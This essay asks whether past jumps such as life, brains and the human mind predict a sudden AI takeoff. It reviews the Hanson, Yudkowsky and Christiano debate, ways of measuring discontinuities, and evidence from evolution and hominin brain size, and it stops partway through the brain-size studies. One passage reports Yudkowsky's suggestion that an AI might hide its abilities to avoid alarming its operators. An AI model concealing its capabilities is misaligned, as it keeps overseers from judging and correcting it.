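# Do past jumps in intelligence support a sudden AI takeoff?

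## What is the argument from past jumps in intelligence, and what counts as a discontinuity?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence to AI that far exceeds human ability. One stage along the way is human-level AI, which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many authors use AGI (artificial general intelligence) or HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) to mean roughly the same thing. A later stage is superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people.

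Forecasters disagree about how long the transition will take and whether it will include an abrupt jump. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change, like the coming of farming or industry, while Yudkowsky expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what its developers intend), later argued for the gradual view, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

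One of the arguments for a jump draws on the deep past. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Past qualitative gains in intelligence, such as the first replicators (molecules that copied themselves), animal brains and human minds, broke sharply with what came before.
2. Advanced AI will be another gain of the same kind.
3. Events of the same kind tend to unfold in the same way.
4. So AI will probably jump too.

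The argument depends on an assumption that writers seldom state, which is that similar events unfold in similar ways. It relies mostly on the human case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page from a research group that studies the likely course of AI, gives the argument in its narrower form: humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than their close relatives, yet the evolutionary distance between them is small. It concludes that the returns to intelligence must have risen sharply somewhere near the human level, and that AI research may meet the same rise. This wording leaves open whether intelligence itself jumped or only what it could achieve.

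Taken at face value, the argument from past jumps is a forecast from a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to a new case to predict it. The forecaster finds how often the outcome occurred within the class, called the base rate, and applies it to the new case. This is the outside view. The inside view starts from a model of the causes at work in the case itself. Freitas-Groff notes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that, on some accounts, reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast even when they feel unintuitive. Freitas-Groff also notes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented, which helps explain why so few people had used reference classes to forecast it.

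Yudkowsky relies on the human precedent more than anyone else does, but not as a base rate. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he reasons that natural selection adds genes slowly and only a few at a time, so whatever separates people from chimpanzees must be a modest addition to a chimpanzee's design. That addition made metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics possible all at once. He concludes that for some possible minds, a small change in design brings a large gain in ability. This is an inside-view claim about how intelligence works, and one case is enough to prove that such minds exist. But the argument needs a different supporting assumption, that AI developers will reach such a design before shallower systems have had time to transform the economy.

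Christiano's main reply is that natural selection was not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness directly. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, though it treats the question as open. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but the critique moved its author only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Anyone who dislikes human evolution as a precedent can offer another, such as the computer or the atomic bomb. The Astral Codex Ten essay uses a borrowed term for this habit, "reference class tennis".

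How suddenly takeoff happens matters for planning. In a gradual takeoff, people could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would see the change coming. A sudden takeoff would require safety work to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and might give the first group to reach human level a decisive advantage.

### Discontinuity and intelligence explosion

A "sudden" takeoff can mean a discontinuity or an intelligence explosion. A discontinuity is an advance much larger and faster than the earlier trend on the same measure would predict. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability caused by AI speeding up the development of better AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) is part of Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project that mapped the hypotheses behind disputes over AI. The paper puts the two ideas in separate modules and excludes self-improvement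 from its definition of a discontinuity.

The project describes several routes to a discontinuity. Only a few breakthroughs may remain, so that the last one covers a large part of the distance to human-level AI. Or the final component may be a "missing gear" without which the rest does little. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also describes a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in. A jump could also start from human-level AI. If far more computing hardware is available than the first such system needs, its owners could immediately copy the system or speed it up.

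An explosion has other requirements. On the software route, where better software raises performance on existing hardware, further improvements must not become steeply harder to find, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and the bottleneck must be intelligence rather than physical processes that more thought can't speed up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this route. On the hardware route, AI designs better or cheaper chips, more AI runs on them, and the larger AI population designs the next chips faster. Total capability could then explode even if no individual system became much smarter.

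Growth can become explosive without a break in trend. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while under hyperbolic growth the doublings get shorter as the quantity rises. If one doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into sixteen years. No point on that curve departs from the trend, because the trend itself is accelerating. AI Impacts therefore holds that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it concedes that the difference might be slight to people living through it. Real systems do not reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually bends such a curve into an S-shape long before then, and nobody knows where the bend would begin for AI research.

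Since either can happen without the other, there are four combinations. With neither, AI passes the human level at something like its earlier pace. With a discontinuity alone, one missing insight carries AI past people and progress then settles down again. With an explosion alone, AI research speeds up by degrees until the pace is extreme. With both, a leap sets off the loop. The project summarised how it understood the public positions of the main disputants, adding a generic sceptic:

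| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around human-level AI, leaving self-improvement aside? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubling every few weeks to months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
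| Capability spread over many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson's answers show that someone can expect no discontinuity and still expect rapid change. World output now doubles about every 25 years, but he expects a new growth mode (a long period of roughly steady exponential growth) in which it doubles within weeks or months. Yudkowsky and Christiano are also closer than their reputation as opponents suggests. Both expect an explosion, but they disagree about what the world will look like before it.

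The argument from past jumps bears mainly on the discontinuity. Human intelligence arose without people redesigning their own brains, so it is not an example of a mind rebuilding itself. Yudkowsky himself says that humans have no experience of this. Someone who rejects the argument entirely can still expect an intelligence explosion, as Christiano does.

### Tests of suddenness

The simplest test is a stopwatch. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of a reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the categories stands an equation:

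rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to supply most of the effort itself, so optimisation power grows with the AI's own ability. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. The guide finds this unpersuasive. It describes the most contestable step as the assumption that the extra effort arriving around human level would either produce explosive growth or bring the crossover close.

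Bostrom measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, which leaves out the earlier years that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. The researcher Tom Davidson starts earlier and asks how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains. The same essay points out an oddity in the terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff. When both are drawn on one graph, the slow curve is higher throughout, because AI has large effects earlier. Yudkowsky thinks this graph is unfair because it assumes superintelligence comes within reach on the same date in both cases, when that date depends on who is right about how ability scales. On his own graph, the slow curve reaches the top later.

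*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The two intervals must not overlap. Otherwise any growing economy would pass, because a one-year doubling always falls within a longer period of growth. Output now grows by a little under 3% a year; a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year and a one-year doubling 100%. Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one, and that the worse version would already change the world a great deal. He also extrapolates from history. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before a slight lengthening. No doubling took less than a third of the time of the one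 before it. A fall directly from 25 years to one would be a far bigger step.

Yudkowsky is happy to bet that the world will come out "fast" on this test, but he objects to using output as the measure. He argues that regulation and slow adoption keep world output on trend whatever happens in the laboratory. If officials can keep self-driving cars off the roads, the technology adds nothing to output, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little when approval takes up most of the time. An AI might also hide its abilities to avoid alarming its operators. He therefore expects growth of perhaps 5% a year right up to a sudden catastrophe, with no period of spectacular growth beforehand.

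He also rejects the idea that a nearly complete precursor must have nearly the full effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but useless as a source of power. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. These examples show that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects, but not how often it does, and Christiano's claim is about what is likely. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to using GDP, both to time the arrival of powerful AI and to judge how suddenly it comes.

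The test has a further weakness, even if no abilities are hidden and no officials obstruct AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to show in the totals until late. A reply beneath the post, evidently Christiano's, works through the simplest case, in which AI and human work substitute perfectly and total output is their sum. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans, because the total then goes from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output has risen from about an eightieth of human output to equality, so the total has almost doubled, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year and human output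 stays constant, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. The economy has grown by just an eighth in the four years before that, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

The same reply raised the estimated chance of a fast takeoff on this test from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow, and the most abrupt scenarios were put below 10%. The main factors it listed that would slow takeoff were that people and AI produce more together than separately, and that chips and experiments take time. It also predicted that the result would be "fast" under some ways of valuing output and "slow" under others.

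AI Impacts measures a jump against its own past. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) is to choose a measure, decide whether its record so far is linear or exponential, work out the average pace, and ask how many years of progress at that pace the new advance represents. The researchers then subtract the years that have actually passed since the previous data point:

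size of the discontinuity = years of earlier progress achieved − years elapsed

If a measure doubles every 10 years and an invention multiplies it by 8, the invention delivers three doublings, or 30 years of progress. If the previous record was four years old, the discontinuity is 30 − 4 = 26 years. AI Impacts' own illustration uses a linear trend. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

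AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure a real surprise. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century's worth of expected progress that arrives in one day, after a century with none, is a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from nothing, since the first scooter of any brand would be infinitely many years ahead of a flat trend. This removes one natural way of scoring the oldest precedents, because there were no replicators before the first one from which to extrapolate a trend. For such cases, AI Impacts looks for a broader measure that already had a history, because an important novelty should show up there too.

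### Measure, scale and unit of time

Whether a gain in intelligence counts as a discontinuity can depend on whether we measure ability or its effects. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, so a historian with the right measure of ability would see no discontinuity, even though everyone who had watched the effects would remember one. A claim that some past gain in intelligence was sudden therefore means little unless it specifies what jumped, because brain size, skill, population and command over the environment need not have increased together.

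The assumed shape of the past trend matters as much. Suppose a measure has risen from 50 to 100 over the past ten years, and an invention lifts it to 800. If the trend was exponential, doubling every decade, the jump is worth 30 years of progress. If it was linear, at five units a year, the jump is worth 140 years, which makes it a large discontinuity rather than a moderate one. A short or noisy record may fit both trends. In doubtful cases AI Impacts leans towards the exponential, which gives smaller discontinuities, but a trend that curves even more sharply can reduce them further. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

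Intelligence has no agreed scale, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls the vertical axis of its own graphs inherently fuzzy. The lack of a scale also makes current AI progress hard to interpret. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ability then grows linearly if each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the last, but exponentially if ability is proportional to compute. They consider it impossible to say definitively which is right.

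Calendar years suit human institutions, but they may also be the wrong unit for measuring progress by minds that think at other speeds. Yudkowsky once made this argument to Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who expected computing power to keep doubling on schedule even after superintelligence. He argued that minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, so there is no reason for their next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half. Progress might look regular when measured in years of thought, even if people outside saw an explosion.

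The spread is wider still for human evolution. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived some seven million years ago. That is about 280,000 generations at 25 years each, so the change was not sudden for the creatures that went through it. But seven million years is little more than 1% of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appeared. The Astral Codex Ten essay applies that share to the history of AI, which it dates from the mid-1950s, and gets about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level machines, though it admits that the comparison is very forced. Developers would have time for only a handful of new models in that year, whereas counting each model as one generation would give them hundreds of thousands.

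## Did life, brains and other new ways of searching for designs break earlier trends?

The argument from past jumps relies not only on the human mind but also on earlier breaks, such as the first replicators and the first animal brains. These are so old that nobody can time them directly, so any claim that they came suddenly depends on a theory of what changed. Yudkowsky offered such a theory in 2008, in blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

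The theory concerns optimisation processes, such as natural selection and human thought, which find rare, well-functioning designs in a large space of possibilities. A car's parts, put together at random, would almost never make something that moves, so the existence of cars needs a better explanation than chance. Yudkowsky measures this rarity in bits. A design with forty bits of optimisation would turn up about once in a trillion random tries, because 2 to the power of 40 is roughly a trillion.

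### Life as the first search

*The First World Takeover* argues that for the first nine billion years, nothing in the universe searched for designs. Things were common because they formed easily or lasted a long time. If one star burned for longer than its neighbours, the next star was no more likely to resemble it. The search began when a molecule, or a ring of molecules, started to copy itself.

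The number of copies mattered little. If the molecule had a one in 10^30 chance of forming and made ten billion copies, someone sampling the universe at random would still have only a one in 10^20 chance of finding it, and all the copies together would weigh far less than a mountain. The copying mattered because it introduced errors, a few of which made better replicators. Those left more copies, which varied in turn, so each round of the search began near the best designs of the previous round. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, replacing several tons of these early replicators with a few dozen cells from a later age reduces the total mass of life but moves its history ahead by billions of years. The lost mass returns after a handful of doublings.

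Hanson accepted this history, except that he thought life had probably begun before the Earth formed. The history is hard to reject, because there was no trend in cumulative search before the first replicator, which therefore broke with the past almost by definition. AI Impacts' method gives it no score for the same reason. Nobody knows how long the change took. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the origin of the first hereditary replicators an unsolved problem and describes a grey zone in which chemistry and evolution overlapped. Networks of molecules that helped each other to form may have evolved to a limited degree before any molecule served as a template for its own copies, in which case the sharpest break in Yudkowsky's history began gradually.

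### Object level and meta level

To compare the later breaks, Yudkowsky separates the meta level, the process that searches, from the object level, the designs it produces. A cat is on the object level, while the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it is on the meta level. That cycle is far simpler than the cat, since it began by accident. Genes hardly ever change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky's exceptions are cells, which made a group of genes succeed or fail together; DNA, which took over storing information from molecules that also did chemical work; and sex, which shuffles genes from different parents into new combinations. He considers these small changes, the sort a good programmer would think of within ten minutes. Biologists nevertheless divide the history of life by them, which suggests to him that even small improvements to a search process have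 enormous effects.

Animal brains are on the usual list of precedents, but Yudkowsky's theory, the most developed one behind that list, does not count them among the exceptions. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned dies with it. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Yudkowsky therefore treats animal brains as products of natural selection that did little cumulative searching of their own until very recently, when humans began to design a wide range of things and pass the designs on through language. Between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans, he writes, not much happened at the meta level, meaning in how the search for designs worked.

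On this view, human thought is the second major way of searching for designs, after natural selection. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new mechanism, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Writing and science then improved human search much as cells and sex had improved natural selection. They also count as small changes, because they left the brain as it was. Teaching the scientific method can't turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, and it would achieve little with chimpanzees.

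In each case so far, a searcher has worked at a roughly constant rate on something other than itself. Its products have still piled up faster and faster, since one invention opens the way to others. An AI that could rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the rewriting, would remove the separation between searcher and product. Yudkowsky describes the result as folding the graph of optimisation in and products out onto itself, and he explains it with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance grows in a straight line:

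distance = speed × time

If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially:

speed = k × distance, so distance = starting distance × e^(k × time)

Yudkowsky also expects a threshold. A weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from access to its own brain. Simple arithmetic shows why the outcome might depend so heavily on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next. Suppose an improvement of one unit lets the AI find a further improvement of r units, which leads to one of r² units, and so on. If r is 0.5, the gains shrink each round and their total approaches two units. If r is 1.1, the gains grow each round and their total has no limit. Yudkowsky thinks only a narrow range of conditions would allow a smooth takeoff between these extremes. The speed of the takeoff also depends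 on how long each round takes. When r is 1.1, the gains grow by 10% per round, which would be sudden if a round took a day but gradual if it took ten years.

Yudkowsky does not expect every new technology to break earlier trends. A series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points would leave the brain's basic design unchanged, and he could well believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. He also calls the whole comparison reasoning by analogy, which he thinks can support qualitative predictions at best.

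*Surprised by Brains* uses the same history to argue against ordinary caution. Two observers who have watched the universe but never seen an intelligence argue about the first talking hominins (humans and all extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees). The sceptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything complicated, and that brains have nothing to build with. The believer replies that the first replicator was just as unprecedented, and that a brain can learn about designs it has not tried from the few it has. Even the believer greatly underestimates brains, predicting that in a billion years they will design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. The dialogue shows that extrapolation can fail badly, but it was written with hindsight. A sceptic who had said the same about any of the many earlier animals would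 have been right.

### Hanson's test against the fossil record

If changes to the meta level matter so much, their effects should be visible in the historical record. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson used the theory to rank innovations by how much each should have sped up the growth of capability. New optimisation processes ranked highest: natural selection, human brains with culture, and fully self-rewriting AI. Improvements to such a process, namely cells, sex, writing and science, came next, and key object-level inventions came last. He then compared the ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. The table gives the dates he used and the verdict Yudkowsky reached on each event five months later.

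| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened up many new designs; whether they also changed the meta level is a matter of taste |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells joined in threads) | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The model case of a change to the meta level |
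| Metazoans (animals) | 0.6 | Opened up many new designs without changing how evolution works |

Hanson found that perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, belonged to the second tier and none to the first. The beginning of human culture was far less noticeable than these. He concluded only that the data do not strongly support the ranking, and he allowed that a poor fossil record might hide a better match. He did not mention that the first event in the theory's top tier could not have appeared on the list, because natural selection was at work before there were cells to fossilise. One of the two matches was also uncertain, since Hanson's original post has a question mark after "sexual".

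He thought recent history was also evidence against the theory. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers, so he doubted that writing caused the change. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He attributed industry to networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

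In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never tried to derive such predictions, and he asked what Hanson meant by the growth of capability. A new kind of wolf that burned 10% more energy to hunt 20% better would replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey were fixed, the same land might then feed fewer wolves. Complexity is no easier to measure. The biologist George Williams had pointed out in the 1960s that the supposedly simple liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog, moving from water to snail to grass to sheep and changing form along the way.

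Yudkowsky would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, but he could not say how sexual reproduction should have affected the fossil record. It ought to speed up adaptation, but it also keeps a population together by mixing its members' genes, which might lead to fewer new species.

In *Life's Story Continues*, he proposes that the speed of evolution depends on how good the designs near the current one are, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the searcher uses them. He guesses, without working through the mathematics, that the speed rises with the logarithm of the population, up to a ceiling. If so, a population of a million would evolve only twice as fast as one of a thousand, and population size would be a poor guide to the speed of evolution.

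With this account, Yudkowsky gave up much of the ranking that Hanson had tested. An innovation could now be huge without changing the meta level, provided that it brought enough good designs within reach, and progress could accelerate exponentially while the searcher stayed the same. Yudkowsky still claimed that if history looked like this without a searcher that improves itself, adding one would make a far bigger difference. Hanson agreed that an innovation's importance depends on much more than whether it is "meta". He had already asked why, if past speed-ups did not come from changes to the meta level, we should expect a future change of that sort to cause one. He also said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed some other data to support them. Yudkowsky answered that how closely the theory had to fit data depended on how much weight he put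 on it. Predicting the economy's next doubling time would require a close fit, he said, but asking whether AI's feedback would fall within the narrow range that allows a soft takeoff required much less.

Yudkowsky is right that fossils are a poor way to measure evolution's search for designs. But if the fossil record is too poor to show whether sex or cells sped evolution up, it can't be used as evidence that they did. The argument about what feedback would do therefore has to rest on how feedback works, with little support from precedent. Yudkowsky does explain well why natural selection so rarely improved itself. It cannot plan, so a better way of evolving spreads only if it also helps its carriers within a generation or two. The rarity of such improvements is thus weak evidence that a designer who can look ahead would find them difficult.

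### The major transitions in evolution

Biologists have a theory that resembles Yudkowsky's meta level. In 1995 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed that complexity had grown through a few major transitions, which changed how living things store and transmit information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein in place of RNA, eukaryotes, sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) adds that after such a transition, units that could once reproduce alone can do so only as parts of something larger. The mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy, descends from a free-living bacterium and can no longer live by itself.

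Cells, DNA and sex appear in both histories, but Szathmáry's 2015 revision no longer counts sex as a separate transition. Sex seems to have arisen together with the eukaryotic cell, perhaps from a looser earlier form, and mating pairs do not become parts of a larger unit. Bacteria also exchange genes, and Szathmáry argues that the genetic code could not have reached its present form without such exchange. Some mixing of genes therefore came before sex, which is Yudkowsky's best example of a change to the meta level. Sex also arose alongside other changes, so nobody can isolate its effect on the speed of evolution.

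Yudkowsky dismissed the eukaryotic cell with a "meh", but Szathmáry calls the divide between prokaryotes and eukaryotes the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. The emerging explanation is that mitochondria supplied more energy per gene, which let cells experiment with more genes. In Yudkowsky's terms, this looks more like a gain in resources than a better method of search. The discontinuity is also a gap between living groups, so it doesn't show how fast the change happened. Even today, the two groups' gene counts overlap at around 10,000.

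Fossils do little to establish when eukaryotes arose. Mills and colleagues date the oldest fossils of eukaryotic type to about 1.65 billion years ago and the oldest that clearly belong to the living group to about 1.05 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the older fossils. Szathmáry says that every transition took several smaller steps. Eukaryotes also did not displace prokaryotes, which arguably still dominate the Earth.

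Not all biologists favour a gradual picture. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (2007) proposes that evolution itself passed from one distinct phase to another where new classes of living things appear explosively. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view, but extinction can produce a similar pattern. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to the capture of a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated that event as unique until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same only 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of just three such species. Mills and colleagues argue that if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second case. When intermediate forms disappear in the same way, the survivors look further apart than their ancestors ever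 were.

Neither Szathmáry nor Mills and colleagues give a measured rate of change before a transition, which one would need to calculate a jump. The list was also never meant as a series of steps towards intelligence. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use it that way, because it includes events that have nothing to do with human origins, such as the evolution of insect-like colonies in naked mole-rats.

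### Transitions in the brain

A list of changes in nervous systems would match the argument about AI more closely. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes five changes in architecture, meaning how information moves through a nervous system and what memory is available to direct that flow.

| Architecture | Example | Flow of information | What could then evolve |
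|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Local links between sensing and movement | Habituation and simple associations |
| Centralised | Flatworms | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Learning that combines senses and depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops that return results to earlier stages | Working memory, and links between events separated in time |
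| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several interacting loops in parallel | Detailed models of the consequences of actions |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents and alters its own flow of information | Efficient use of symbolic language, accumulation of culture |

They say such transitions need not be sudden or dramatic. A new architecture may spread because it does an old job with fewer resources, as when loops reuse the same cells where a one-way network would need extra layers. The animals might gain no new ability at first, in which case a forecaster looking for a jump at the time of the change would not find one. The change would instead affect what their descendants could evolve.

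Barron and colleagues also give animal brains a larger role than Yudkowsky does. When a population can adapt to new conditions by learning, fewer of its members die for lack of the right genes, so it keeps more genetic variety for later evolution to draw on. If that is right, learning did change how natural selection works, long before humans. The last transition they describe also qualifies Yudkowsky's picture of an unchanging human brain, since people can reorganise how they think even though they cannot redesign their neurons. However, brains do not fossilise, and Barron and colleagues explain how each transition could have happened but do not measure how fast it did.

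Estimates of when the first nervous systems appeared differ by about 100 million years, many times longer than humans have been evolving separately from chimpanzees. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* puts them at around 560 million years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) places them late in the Ediacaran, the geological period that ended about 539 million years ago. But according to *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026), the common ancestor of jellyfish and most other animals already had neurons, and those two lines separated more than 650 million years ago. There may also be no single event to date, since Moroz and Romanova (2023), in *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, argue that neurons evolved more than once, perhaps three times. Some parts of neurons, including the protein channels they use to fire, are older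 than any animal.

### The Cambrian radiation

Biologists do have measured rates for the Cambrian radiation, the spread of the main animal groups around 540 million years ago. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) reports that the diversity appears in the rocks within about 20 to 25 million years, but treats the idea of an explosive burst of genetic innovation as misleading. In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled a similar objection, that the changes were unremarkable at the time and stand out only because the groups that separated then later became so different.

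*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated how fast animals changed before, during and after the radiation, along each branch of a dated family tree. It used 203 protein genes from 66 kinds of organism and 2,232 physical characters. The rate of physical change peaked in the latest Ediacaran and earliest Cambrian, then declined. On the fastest branches, most of them within the last 10 million years before the Cambrian, the rate was more than 12 times the average for the tree. Genetic change peaked earlier and much lower, at about twice the average. The pattern for physical characters held on three rival timescales, and on each the rate climbed gradually from a low in the middle of the Ediacaran.

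By AI Impacts' formula, 10 million years at 12 times the average pace would amount to 120 million years of ordinary change, a discontinuity of 110 million years. This estimate is generous because it uses the fastest branches, assumes that they kept up their pace throughout, and substitutes an average for the whole tree for the earlier trend. The earlier trend is poorly known because some of the older intervals in the data contain only one or two branches. Still, the acceleration looks real, and it took tens of millions of years to build up.

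These rates are closer to what Yudkowsky wanted to measure than population or body count, although they don't distinguish useful changes from others. They also fit his later account better than they fit the ranking Hanson tested. The burst came with the rise of animals, which Yudkowsky had classed as opening up new designs without changing how evolution searches.

Guo and colleagues found that characters for embryonic development rose first. The 299 nervous-system characters, which they followed separately, and the characters for movement showed the smallest and slowest rise. Some biologists have suggested that a Cambrian "information revolution", in which animals came to sense and process much more about their surroundings, drove the radiation. Guo and colleagues report that the physical traits behind this and similar proposals evolved fastest before the ecological changes they are supposed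 to explain. That order is uncertain for nervous systems, because the paper dates their fastest evolution to the middle Ediacaran in one passage and to the early Cambrian in another.

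## Was the change from ape to human sudden?

The argument from past jumps depends most on humans, who left far better evidence than the first replicators or nervous systems. Fossil skulls show brain size, stone tools show some of what their makers could do, and psychologists can test living apes. These sources cover different abilities and periods.

### Brain size

The space inside a fossil skull closely matches the size of the brain that filled it. McHenry (1995), in *Tempo and Mode in Human Evolution*, put the average brain of *Australopithecus afarensis*, an upright-walking hominin of about 4 to 2.8 million years ago, at 384 cubic centimetres. A chimpanzee's averages 395 and a modern human's 1,350. The increase from 384 to 1,350 is 1.8 doublings. The midpoints of the *A. afarensis* and modern human time ranges are about 3.2 million years apart, so brain size doubled on average once every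 1.8 million years.

A larger sample gives almost the same answer. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. The natural logarithm of brain size rose by 0.416 per million years, so:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.416 ≈ 1.7 million years

That is about 67,000 generations, assuming 25 years per generation. Each generation's brains would have been larger than the last generation's by roughly one part in 100,000, or about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre.

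An average pace can hide bursts, and palaeontologists have long disagreed about whether brains grew gradually or by punctuated equilibrium, in which brief spurts interrupt long periods of little change. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) fitted six models of brain size over time to skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago, grouped into 200,000-year intervals. Steady growth fitted far better than the other five models, which included random drift, no change, and a single leap from one stable size to another.

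Average hominin brain size can rise because existing lineages evolve larger brains, because a large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one dies out. In the study's analysis, growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase when the fossils were classified into few species and 64% when they were classified into many. New species contributed most a little before two million years ago, when early *Homo* appears in the fossil record.

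In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls while also allowing for body size. Most skulls had no matching body weight, and some had doubtful dates or species names, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, and the splitting of species did not predict larger brains. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours a model in which growth accelerated.

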